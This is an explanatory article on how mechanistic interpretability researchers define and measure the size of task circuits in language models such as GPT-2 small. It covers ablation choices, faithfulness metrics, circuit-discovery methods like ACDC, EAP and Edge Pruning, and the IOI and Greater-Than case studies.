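# How Much of a Neural Network Does a Task Use? Measuring Circuit Size in Language Models

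## What a circuit is and what its size counts

A circuit is the part of a neural network that causes its behaviour on one particular task. Circuits are studied in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning research that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers apply the idea mostly to language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A model that completes "Mary and John went out; John gave a drink to" with "Mary" contains millions or billions of learned numbers, and it is not obvious how many of them matter to that completion. One way to answer is to find the circuit and measure its size, which might be given as 26 attention heads or 3% of the connections. To interpret such a figure, a reader needs to know what was counted as a part and how the rest was shown to be unnecessary.

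### The transformer as a graph

The language models in this literature are transformers. Many of the results concern GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by today's standards, but *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) calls it the model that circuit researchers study most often.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description that most later work relies on. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that passes through the whole model. Each layer computes something from the current stream and adds the result to it. At the end, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher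 logit means a higher probability.

Attention heads are one of the two kinds of component that do the computing in between. A head moves information from one position in the text to another, for example from a name at the start to the position of the last word. Each head computes queries, keys and values. The match between queries and keys determines which positions the head draws on, and the values determine what it takes from them. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. The heads in a layer work independently, and each adds its output to the stream.

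An MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) gives its computation as

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Here W_in and W_out are learned matrices, b_in and b_out are learned offsets, and σ is a nonlinear function that pushes most negative values close to zero. In GPT-2 small, W_in expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, and W_out brings them back to 768. An MLP neuron is one of the 3,072 values that σ outputs. The model has 12 such blocks, for a total of 36,864 neurons. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists the blocks' dimensions.

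Every component adds to the same stream, so its output can reach every later component. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph. The nodes are the heads and MLP blocks, plus the input and the final logits, and an edge runs from each node to each later one. Most researchers draw three edges from an earlier node to a head, since the head's queries, keys and values can each depend on that node separately. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Of these, 31,320 go into heads. A head in layer ℓ, counting from zero, has 1 + 13ℓ nodes before it, and this number is multiplied by three edges per node and 12 heads per layer, then summed over all 12 layers. Another 1,014 edges go into the MLP blocks and 157 into the logits. A circuit is a subgraph made up of some of these nodes or edges.

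### Active units and relevant units

When a model processes an input, every unit takes some value, called its activation. Activation space is the space of all the values that the units can take, and each input corresponds to one point in it. A unit can have a large activation without being used for the task. For example, a neuron that outputs the same large value on every text contributes nothing to the choice between "Mary" and "John".

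Real models contain units rather like this. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point to outlier neurons with activations up to 20 times larger than those of others in the same layer. They use this to criticize an earlier study that looked for a "language network" inside models by picking the neurons whose activations differed most between sentences and lists of non-words. That method is likely to include outliers, and disturbing an outlier can ruin a model's performance on every task, so the damage is poor evidence that the selected neurons are specific to language. Circuit researchers therefore change an activation on purpose and measure the effect on the model's output on a defined task.

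### What counts as a task

A task here has clean inputs, corrupted inputs and a score. For subject–verb agreement, a clean input is "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for a plural verb, and the corrupted input is "The key on the cabinet", which calls for a singular one. The score is the probability the model gives to verbs that agree with the clean subject, minus the probability it gives to verbs that do not.

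The example with Mary and John comes from indirect object identification (IOI), a task that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced in what became the standard case study. They generated sentences from 15 templates and scored the model by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other. GPT-2 small averages 3.56, a gap that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", and it gives the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Their corrupted sentences keep the template but use three unrelated names, so no name is the obvious answer.

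The measured size of a circuit depends partly on the choice of corrupted inputs. Clean and corrupted sentences share their grammar and most of their words, so a component that handles only what they share makes no difference to the comparison. The part of the model that researchers say a task uses is usually the part that responds to the differences between the two sets of inputs. The count can therefore exclude many of the components that the model uses to process English in general.

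### Three ways to remove a part

Ablating a unit means replacing its activation with something that lacks the task information. Suppose a head's output at the end of a sentence carries the name "Mary". Zero ablation sets that output to zero, which deletes both the name and the information that a name comes next. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many sentences with other names, which removes "Mary" but keeps the information that a name comes next. Counterfactual ablation, also called resample ablation or activation patching, replaces it with the head's output on one corrupted sentence, so the head carries a wrong or irrelevant name.

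Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on a unit's usual average. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used means instead. The choice of ablation also changes what belongs in the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this with a toy transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. The program reports, at each point in a string, what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge in this model carries only the positions of the characters. Positions are the same for every string, so counterfactual ablation of the edge changes nothing and the edge can be left out. Zero ablation removes the positions and makes the program fail, so the edge has to stay. Both results are correct, but for slightly different tasks, because only zero ablation treats working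 out a character's position as part of the task.

### Faithfulness, completeness, minimality

Faithfulness is the share of the full model's score that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. With s(M) for the score of the full model, s(C) for the score with only the circuit intact, and s(∅) for the score when the whole model runs on corrupted activations,

faithfulness = (s(C) − s(∅)) / (s(M) − s(∅))

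Suppose a model scores 0.8 on the agreement task, the fully corrupted model scores −0.6 because it now ranks singular verbs above plural ones, and the circuit alone scores 0.59. Faithfulness is then 1.19 / 1.4, or 85%. Faithfulness can exceed 100% if the circuit omits parts that lower the model's score. Wang and colleagues used a simpler ratio, s(C) / s(M), which agrees with the formula when the corrupted score is zero. Their IOI circuit of 26 heads scored 87% by that ratio.

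A circuit can be faithful and still leave out much of what the model can use for the task. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical sub-circuits running in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. One of them alone is perfectly faithful, but ablating it leaves the full model able to produce the answer with the other. Completeness requires that, for every set K of units in the circuit, removing K leaves the circuit and the full model with similar scores, so that |s(C∖K) − s(M∖K)| stays small.

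GPT-2 small has backup components of this kind. Three "name mover" heads normally copy the right name to the output, but when Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the score fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The team then added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. The resulting circuit, the best known in the field, is fairly faithful but fails the hardest test of completeness. A search for the worst case found sets K whose removal left the scores of the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

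A circuit is minimal if every unit in it contributes to the task. If the IOI circuit included a head that tracks only the verb's tense, it would not be minimal, because removing that head would never change the score. Formally, for every unit v, there must be some set K of other units such that removing v changes the score once K has been removed. Removing K first accounts for redundancy, since if two sub-circuits are identical, removing a unit from one has no effect until the other is removed. All 26 heads in the IOI circuit pass this test, though for some the effect is as small as 1% of the original score.

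A circuit can be minimal in this sense without being the smallest one that does the task. The two sub-circuits together are minimal, but one of them alone does the task at half the size. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) instead uses "minimal" for the candidate that keeps the fewest units, which is closer to what a measurement of size needs. Circuit size is the number of units or edges in the smallest circuit found that reaches a stated faithfulness. The definition includes "found" because search methods only approximate the smallest circuit. It does not require completeness, so the circuit it measures is enough for the task but can leave out components the model would otherwise fall back on. For example, Wang and colleagues also tested a reduced circuit without the backup heads, and it came within 0.1 of the full model's score.

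### A fraction of what?

The engaged fraction is a circuit's size divided by the number of units or edges of the same kind in the whole model. It measures how much of the model the circuit takes up, and it depends heavily on the kind of unit. Wang and colleagues describe the IOI circuit as 1.1% of the model's pairs of head and token position, since each head in it matters only at certain words. The same circuit includes 18% of the model's heads. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lists it as 1,041 edges, about 3% of the graph. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP blocks running when they tested the circuit, but in a separate check, ablating all the MLP blocks after the first layer together made the model unable to do the task. If the blocks left running count as part of the circuit, it includes every MLP neuron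 in the model.

| Unit of count | In the IOI circuit | In GPT-2 small | Engaged fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head at one token position | 26 | about 2,400 | 1.1% |
| Edge | 1,041 | 32,923 | 3.2% |
| Head | 26 | 144 | 18% |
| Head or MLP block | 38 | 156 | 24% |
| MLP neuron | 36,864 | 36,864 | 100% |

The total number of edges also depends on what counts as an edge. Conmy and colleagues count 32,923, while Hanna and colleagues count 32,491. The difference of 432 is three per head, which matches the number added by also counting the links from each head's own query, key and value inputs to the head. Without the split into queries, keys and values, the graph has 11,611 edges. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) considers only links between heads and has 28,512 candidates. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives each component a separate node at every token position,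 which gives about 593,000 edges for one form of the IOI prompt. A circuit of 1,000 edges would be 3% of the usual graph and less than 0.2% of the position-aware one.

The units also differ in size. One MLP block in GPT-2 small has as many parameters as 24 attention heads, yet a block and a single head each count as one node. This can matter in practice. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that MLP blocks make up about 4% of the nodes in Llama-3.2-3B but as much as 41% of a circuit. Two engaged fractions are comparable only if they count the same kind of unit, in graphs drawn the same way.

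### Two questions and three views

How large is the part of a model that a task uses, and does it grow with task complexity? Task complexity here means the amount of computation a task demands, such as the number of steps or entities to track. Mondorf and colleagues raised the second question with a small transformer they had trained to edit strings. Its circuit for swapping the order of two strings kept 39% of the activations they considered, a larger share than for any other operation. They suggested that more complex operations "engage a greater portion of the model's activation space". Engagement here means causal relevance under ablation, and their units are the individual numbers that attention and MLP blocks output, not MLP neurons in the sense above.

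On the first question, one view is that tasks use small parts of a model. Hanna and colleagues (2025) describe circuits as generally no more than 5% of a model, and report averages across five models of 0.71% of edges for subject–verb agreement and 3.00% for a question about the colours of objects. Another view is that tasks share a broad set of components. Li and Subramani found that ablating a different task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks hurt a task about as much as ablating its own. A third view is that there is no single size, because the size depends on how it is measured. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) needed 1,000 edges to reach 85% faithfulness on IOI in a further-trained copy of GPT-2 small, and 16,000, about half the graph, to reach 95%.

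## How circuit size is estimated

Elimadi's two figures for IOI, 1,000 edges at one target and 16,000 at another, are two points on one curve. Most researchers who report a circuit size read it off a curve like this, and they draw it in roughly the same way. They give every unit or edge a score for how much it matters to the task, and rank them by that score. They keep the top k, ablate everything else and measure faithfulness. After repeating this for many values of k, they take the smallest k that reaches a target such as 85%. As a function of k, faithfulness is

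F(k) = (circuit score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

F(k) is the faithfulness ratio defined earlier, with the top k as the circuit and the full model's score as the clean score. Plotting F(k) against k gives the size-faithfulness curve.

### A worked example

A hypothetical model has five components, which add fixed amounts of 2.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the task score. The clean score is 4 and the corrupted score is 0.

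| k | Component added | Circuit score | F(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 100% |

Three components reach 85% and four reach 95%, so the circuit size is 3 or 4 depending on the target. Real curves also tend to rise steeply and then flatten, but the flat part can contain thousands of edges. Hanna and colleagues (2025) chose 85% partly to leave out these edges, which each add very little.

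Some components lower the model's score on the task. Suppose the model has a sixth component that contributes −0.5, reducing the clean score to 3.5. It ranks fourth by absolute value, and F(k) for k = 1 to 6 is now 57%, 86%, 103%, 89%, 97% and 100%. The curve rises above 95% at k = 3, falls below it at k = 4 and rises above it again at k = 5, so a researcher has to decide whether the first crossing counts. Ranking by signed value would put the harmful component last, and the circuits of four and five components would then score higher. Hanna and colleagues (2024) still rank by absolute value, because a component that lowers the score is part of how the model behaves on the task.

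Mistakes in the ranking can make circuits look larger. If a method wrongly ranks the component worth 1.0 in the original five fourth, F(k) becomes 50%, 65%, 72.5%, 97.5%, and the size at 85% rises from three to four. Finding a circuit of k components that reaches the target therefore gives only an upper bound on the smallest size, because a better search might find a smaller circuit.

### Patching one edge at a time

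The most direct score for an edge is the change in the task score when that edge alone carries its corrupted activation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write it as

effect of E = | L(x_clean | do(E = e_corr)) − L(x_clean) |

Here L is the task score on the clean input, and do(E = e_corr) means overwriting the activation on edge E with its corrupted value. Each edge needs its own forward pass (one complete run of the model on an input), so GPT-2 small needs about 32,000 passes per example. CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 13 billion parameters, has 3.88 million edges (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*), and each pass through it is also far slower. Syed and colleagues could run exact patching on a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, but not on GPT-2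 small.

Each score is exact for ablating its edge alone, but a circuit test ablates thousands of edges at once, and their effects may not add up. If two edges carry the same information and either is enough, ablating one changes nothing, so both score zero and fall to the bottom of the ranking. If 4 points of the model's performance depend on having both edges, each edge scores 4, and the scores sum to 8 even though ablating both removes only 4 points.

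Researchers can also patch in the other direction, putting one clean activation into a corrupted run and measuring how much of the score returns. Li and Subramani compute their scores this way. Each of the two interchangeable edges then restores the whole score and ranks high, but the two edges that must work together restore nothing when patched one at a time. Neither direction ranks both kinds of pair well.

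### Greedy pruning: ACDC

Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), the method of Conmy and colleagues, deals with part of this problem by removing edges in sequence. It starts with the full graph G and works backwards from the output. At each component it takes the incoming edges one by one, replaces each with its corrupted activation and checks how far the model's predictions move. The measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. With H for the graph that remains so far, ACDC removes an edge permanently if

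D_KL(G ‖ H without the edge) − D_KL(G ‖ H) < τ

and otherwise puts it back. The researcher chooses the threshold τ, and a larger τ gives a smaller circuit.

ACDC tests each edge with the earlier removals still in place, so it keeps one of the two interchangeable edges. It removes the first because doing so has no effect, and the second then becomes essential. Which edge remains depends on the order of the tests. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected their results in one case.

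On Greater-Than, the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On IOI, however, it missed the heads that lower the score unless τ was very small. On two toy transformers compiled from known programs, it recovered the exact circuit at any τ with zero ablation but did poorly with corrupted activations.

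ACDC still needs about one forward pass per edge, and a new run for every value of τ. Bhaskar and colleagues ran it on 200 IOI examples with GPT-2 small, which took 18,783 seconds (more than five hours) on one H100 GPU.

Comparing tasks at the same τ is risky because τ limits the damage from each removal but not the total. Suppose ten components contribute 0.4 each to a task's score of 4, and ACDC judges removals by the drop in this score, with τ = 0.5. Each removal lowers the score by only 0.4, so ACDC removes all ten components and returns an empty circuit. For the five-component model above, the same τ leaves the three largest components and 90% faithfulness, so the task that is spread more widely appears to need fewer components.

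### Edge attribution patching

Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed, replaces the thousands of separate runs with one calculation of slopes. Syed and colleagues applied it to every edge in the graph and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). The score of an edge is

Δ_e L = (e_corr − e_clean)ᵀ · ∂L/∂e_clean

The first factor is the change in the activation between the clean and the corrupted input. The second is the gradient, which is the slope of the task score with respect to that activation, measured at its clean value. Their product is the predicted effect of the patch, assuming the slope stays constant between the clean and corrupted values. Two forward passes, one on each input, give the activations. One backward pass, the calculation used in training to find gradients, gives the slopes for all edges at once. These three passes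 replace about 32,000. In Bhaskar and colleagues' timing test, EAP took 21 seconds.

EAP's scores can be inaccurate because the slope can change. Syed and colleagues compared the scores with exact patching on the Python documentation task and found a weak match, with an R² of 0.27, which means that one set of scores accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. When they gradually moved a badly misjudged edge from its clean to its corrupted value, the task score levelled off, so the initial slope exaggerated the total change. EAP was still better overall than ACDC at identifying the edges of circuits that people had found by hand, so its ranking of edges can be useful even when the individual scores are poor.

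Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, worked out where the error comes from. If δ is the change in an activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, then

error = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

so the error is mostly the curvature of the score along the path of the patch. One might expect the curvature to arise at the patched component itself, from the nonlinear function inside an MLP neuron, for example. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature from the rest of the network was 2 to 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with it. A correction based on the neuron's own curvature made the estimates worse than no correction.

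They then measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. Across fourteen model-task pairs, this error ranged from 7% to 69%. It was between 15% and 22% on IOI, but above 40% on factual recall in every model (53% in Llama-3.1-8B). Part of the gap may come from the corruption rather than the task, because the factual prompts had a random token swapped in, a harsher change than the name swap in the IOI prompts.

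Such errors matter for circuit size if they change which components are included. In GPT-2 small, a head in layer 4 that detects repeated names ranks 7th on IOI by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. A circuit made of the top 20 heads by attribution patching would therefore leave it out. Attribution patching still found 95% of the top 20 heads by exact patching, so it misses about one head on this well-behaved task.

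Zhang and Wang's correction computes the curvature term directly, which takes two backward passes per head. On IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the error from 19.8% to 8.4%, and splitting the patch into five steps reduced it to 3.5%. The correction can increase the error when the activations change a lot. On IOI in Pythia-410M, a smaller model, the one-step version raised the error from 22% to 47%, and it took five steps to bring it down to 18%. The correction also loses EAP's main advantage, because it handles heads one at a time. Zhang and Wang therefore suggest applying it only where the curvature term is large compared with the original estimate. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

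### Averaging the slope: EAP-IG

EAP misses an edge's effect entirely when the slope at the clean input is zero. Suppose a task score rises by one point as an activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, corrupting it lowers the task score by one point. But the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

Hanna and colleagues (2024) fixed this by measuring the slope at several points between the two inputs and taking the average, a technique known as integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, gives the edge from component u to component v the score

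(z′_u − z_u)ᵀ · (1/m) Σ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂z_v, summed over k = 1, …, m

The term (z′_u − z_u) is the change in u's output when the input is corrupted. Inside the sum, z and z′ are the clean and corrupted inputs as lists of token vectors, so the model runs on m different blends of the two sentences. With m = 5, the number they used, and an activation that changes linearly with the blend, the flat example gives slopes of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and an estimated loss of 0.6 points. This is still too small, but the edge no longer disappears from the ranking. The method takes about five times as long as EAP, and the number of passes it needs does not depend on the number of edges.

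The blends also allow KL divergence as the score. EAP cannot use it because the unpatched model's divergence from itself is zero, the minimum, so the slope there is zero for every edge.

Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. For subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had scored the edge from the input to the first MLP block too low, though almost everything else depends on it. Many of the edges it chose also led out of components that received no clean input. Edges like these cannot carry information, and removing them left the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits empty and the 1,000-edge circuit with 807 edges. A reported k can therefore overstate how many edges carry information.

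EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six tasks when both used the task score, but it did not always match exact patching. On IOI, circuits from exact patching soon passed 80% faithfulness, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off near 60%. With an 80% target, only exact patching therefore gives a circuit size within the range tested. EAP-IG did better on IOI when it used KL divergence instead of the task score. Its advantage over EAP lay in the top 50 or so edges, where its ranking was closer to the exact one. Its estimates of individual edges' effects were not consistently more accurate than EAP's.

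### Relevance patching

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep EAP's speed and change the slopes. Relevance patching (RelP) multiplies the change in activation by a coefficient ρ in place of the gradient:

score of n = (n(x_patch) − n(x_original))ᵀ · ρ

The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that divides a network's output among its parts, layer by layer, while trying to keep the total constant. In a transformer, this means running the usual backward pass with some quantities held fixed. These are the attention weights, which set how much a head takes from each position; the scaling factors that normalize each layer's input; and the factor by which an MLP neuron's nonlinear function multiplies its input. Where the model multiplies two activations, each gets half the credit. With these quantities fixed, the model gives the same output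 as the original on that input, but its output changes linearly, so a function that is flat at one point cannot make the slope vanish.

Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with exact patching in eight models, using 100 pairs of IOI prompts. RelP's biggest gain over attribution patching was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with exact patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as EAP.

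In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared RelP with integrated gradients on subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. They plotted faithfulness and completeness against k. Completeness is the same ratio as faithfulness, but computed after ablating the top k and keeping everything else. For a good circuit, faithfulness reaches 1 and completeness reaches 0 at a small k. RelP did better in almost every setting and used one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten.

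RelP freezes the attention weights, treating them as constants, so it passes no credit back through a head's queries and keys. A component that matters only because it changes where a later head attends therefore scores zero, however large its real effect. This is a concern for IOI, where some heads work by steering the name movers toward the right name.

### Learned masks

All the scores so far treat edges separately and leave the combination to chance. Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, searches for a good combination directly. It attaches a number z between 0 and 1 to every edge, and the receiving component gets the blend

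z · (clean activation) + (1 − z) · (corrupted activation)

Gradient descent adjusts all the z values together while the model's weights stay fixed. The training objective combines the KL divergence between the output and the full model's output with a penalty that pushes the share of removed edges toward a target. After training, the edges with z above a cut-off such as 0.5 form the circuit.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on IOI sentences from 30 templates. Each method removed 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges. Lower KL divergence is better, and a circuit that picks at random between the two names would score 0.69.

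| Method | Time, 200 examples | KL, 200 examples | Time, 100,000 examples | KL, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 18,783 s | 0.92 | not run | not run |
| EAP | 21 s | 3.47 | 12,260 s | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 s | 0.25 | 3,042 s | 0.20 |

The comparison favors Edge Pruning, which trains on the same quantity the table reports, whereas EAP cannot use KL divergence. Still, Edge Pruning's circuit with 1.2% of the edges was as faithful as ACDC's with 3.2%, so the choice of search method alone changed the measured circuit size for one task in one model by a factor of more than 2.6.

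A scoring method ranks all the edges once, and the same ranking gives a circuit of any size k. Edge Pruning needs a separate training run for each target size, and the circuit at one size need not contain the smaller ones. It also uses a lot of memory. Bhaskar and colleagues needed 32 H100 processors to run it on CodeLlama-13B. Training may produce a mask that gets the right outputs by a route the full model does not normally use. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent what the full model computes.

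### Choosing the least harmful replacement

The methods above also depend on what goes in place of an ablated activation. If a head's output carries "Mary" and the replacement carries "Sally", the patch takes away the right answer and also argues for a wrong one. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing, and argue that only deletion measures how much the model needs the component. Their optimal ablation replaces a component A with the constant that does the least damage,

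a* = argmin over a of E[ L(M_A(X, a), M(X)) ]

Here M(X) is the full model's output on a random task input X, M_A(X, a) is the output with component A held at the value a, and L is the difference between them. Gradient descent improves a, starting from the component's mean.

No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than a*. Zero and mean ablation each insert a constant, and a* is by definition at least as good as any other constant. Resample ablation inserts a random value, so its expected damage is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the damage from the best one. On IOI in GPT-2 small, for the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resample ablation. By this reasoning, most of the damage measured with the older methods comes from spoofing.

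When ablating parts does less damage, F(k) is higher at the same k, so the circuit is smaller. Li and Janson report smaller circuits with this method than with other ablations. The method is impractical with ACDC or EAP because the best constants depend on which other parts are missing, and relearning them for every candidate circuit would take far too long. Li and Janson instead learn the constants and a mask together. Their search method, uniform gradient sampling (UGS), estimates the probability that each edge belongs to the circuit. At every training step, it sets each edge to fully on, fully off or partly on, and uses the slopes at the partly-on settings to update the probabilities.

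### Measured sizes and fixed sizes

The k at which F(k) crosses a target is an estimate of circuit size, and it can differ between tasks. Hanna and colleagues (2025) required the circuits for subject–verb agreement and the question about coloured objects to reach 85%, and the coloured-objects circuit needed about four times as many edges.

Another estimate is the smallest number of features whose absolute attribution scores make up 90% of the total across all features. The features often come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rebuilds a model's activations from a small number of learned directions. In the five-component example, this estimate is three, the same as for 90% faithfulness, because the scores there are exact and the effects are additive.

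The two estimates can differ widely when the scores are noisy. Suppose the same five components are in a model with 1,000 others that do nothing, and the scoring method mistakenly gives each of those a score of 0.001. The total is now 5.0, and 90% of it is 4.5. The five real components account for only 4.0, so the attribution count must include 500 idle ones to reach 4.5, which brings it to 505. Faithfulness still reaches 90% with three components, since ablating an idle component doesn't affect performance. The attribution count takes less compute because it needs no ablation runs, but it measures how concentrated the scores are and doesn't directly test whether the counted components are enough for the task.

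In other designs, researchers fix the circuit size beforehand, for example by keeping the top 0.1%, 2.5% or 10% of units for every task. The sizes therefore cannot show that one task needs more units than another. Suppose a model has 1,000 units. Task A is the five-component task, and task B draws its 4 points from 100 units worth 0.04 each. Keeping 2.5% gives both tasks a circuit of 25 units, even though reaching 85% faithfulness takes 3 units for A and 85 for B. The faithfulness of the 25-unit circuits, 100% for A and 25% for B, would show that B is spread more widely, but not how many more units it needs.

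Fixed sizes are useful for other comparisons. Bhaskar and colleagues held the size constant to see which method found the most faithful circuit. Equal sizes also make it easier to measure how much two circuits overlap. A common measure is intersection over union, the number of shared edges divided by the number in either circuit. If one circuit has 100 edges and another has 1,000, their intersection over union cannot exceed 10%, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

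### Scoring a method over many sizes

A ranking of methods at one size could change at another. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, avoid picking one. They have each method produce circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges through 1% and 10% up to 100%, and measure the faithfulness of each. They then compute two areas, where k is now a fraction of the model:

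CPR = ∫ F(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − F(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the size-faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line F = 1, and zero is best. When a circuit outperforms the full model because it leaves out harmful parts, the excess improves CPR but worsens CMD. In the five-component example, connecting the points with straight lines gives a CPR of 0.725 and a CMD of 0.275. With the misranked component, CMD rises to 0.33.

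MIB measures circuits made of edges, nodes or parts of nodes in the same unit, edges. A whole node counts as all its outgoing edges, and a fraction of a node's output dimensions counts as that fraction of its edges. Methods that select whole nodes score poorly because each node adds many edges to the count.

These are some of the CMD scores for IOI, all with counterfactual ablation:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
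|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 |

EAP-IG did best on average across MIB's tasks and models. Arora and colleagues later ran RelP on the benchmark and found that it beat the other attribution methods. Surprisingly, exact patching came far behind on Qwen, even though it has no approximation error. It also did worse than a random ranking at finding a circuit that the benchmark's creators had built into a small model. Mueller and colleagues point out that they had to use fewer examples for exact patching, and that the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many are missing.

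In MIB, circuits found with counterfactual ablation also beat those found with mean or optimal ablation. The benchmark tests every circuit with counterfactual ablation, which gives circuits found the same way an advantage, and Mueller and colleagues say they expected this result. They also used a simplified version of optimal ablation, in which they learned the constants beforehand and passed them to EAP.

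CPR and CMD can help show which method to trust, but they barely reflect differences in size among small circuits. Half of the area lies above 50% of the edges, and only a twentieth lies below 5%, where most published circuits fall. If one method reached full faithfulness with 0.5% of the edges and another needed 1%, the second circuit would be twice as large, but their CMD scores would differ by only about 0.005, which is less than one unit in the last digit MIB reports.

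## The view that a task uses a small part of the model

Researchers first came to this view by tracing circuits by hand. Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by working backwards from the output, using a method they called path patching. They replaced one head's direct contribution to the logits with its value on a corrupted sentence, and measured how much the score changed. Only a few heads in the last layers made much difference. They then looked for the heads that feed those few, and repeated this until they reached the names in the sentence.

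The heads they found carry out a short procedure. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before. Four other heads carry that information to the last word, where they shift the name movers' attention away from "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name, "Mary".

If the model works by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, and GPT-2 small gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they inserted an extra mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit, but the result is still some evidence that the model uses these heads for the task.

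The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the heads in the model, which is not a small part, but the circuit includes only 1.1% of the pairs of head and token position. Both figures are reasonable, but the first is a share of the components the model has available for every sentence, and the second is a share of the computation on one sentence.

### Greater-Than

The count for the IOI circuit left out the MLP blocks. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) included them in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* and found that they did most of the computing. The task is to complete a span of years with a valid end year. The score is the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones, and GPT-2 small averages 81.7%. In the corrupted sentences, the start year ends in 01, so almost any end year is valid.

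Their circuit has seven heads, which bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and the last four MLP blocks, which raise the probability of later years. These are 11 of the model's 156 components, or 7%. When they corrupted the rest of the model, the score was 72.7%, about 89% of the original. When they corrupted the circuit instead, the score fell to −36.6%, so the other 145 components could not do the task without it. Some of that drop may come from the spoofing that Li and Janson describe, since the corrupted components push the model toward years just after 01.

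The figure of 11 somewhat understates the circuit's size, because the seven heads still received their normal input from earlier layers. Hanna and colleagues (2023) also traced that input, which added four early MLP blocks and three heads. The resulting circuit has 18 components, 12% of the total, and scores 71.5%. Even in this version, the heads' queries came from an uncorrupted model.

Counting whole MLP blocks, by contrast, makes the circuit look too large. When Hanna and colleagues (2023) separately patched each of the 3,072 neurons in one late block, most had almost no effect. No single neuron can compute greater-than, but the ten most important together compute a rough version of it, and the top 100 or 200 compute a sharper one. Researchers have since traced whole circuits at the level of neurons, and Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits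 as SAE features.

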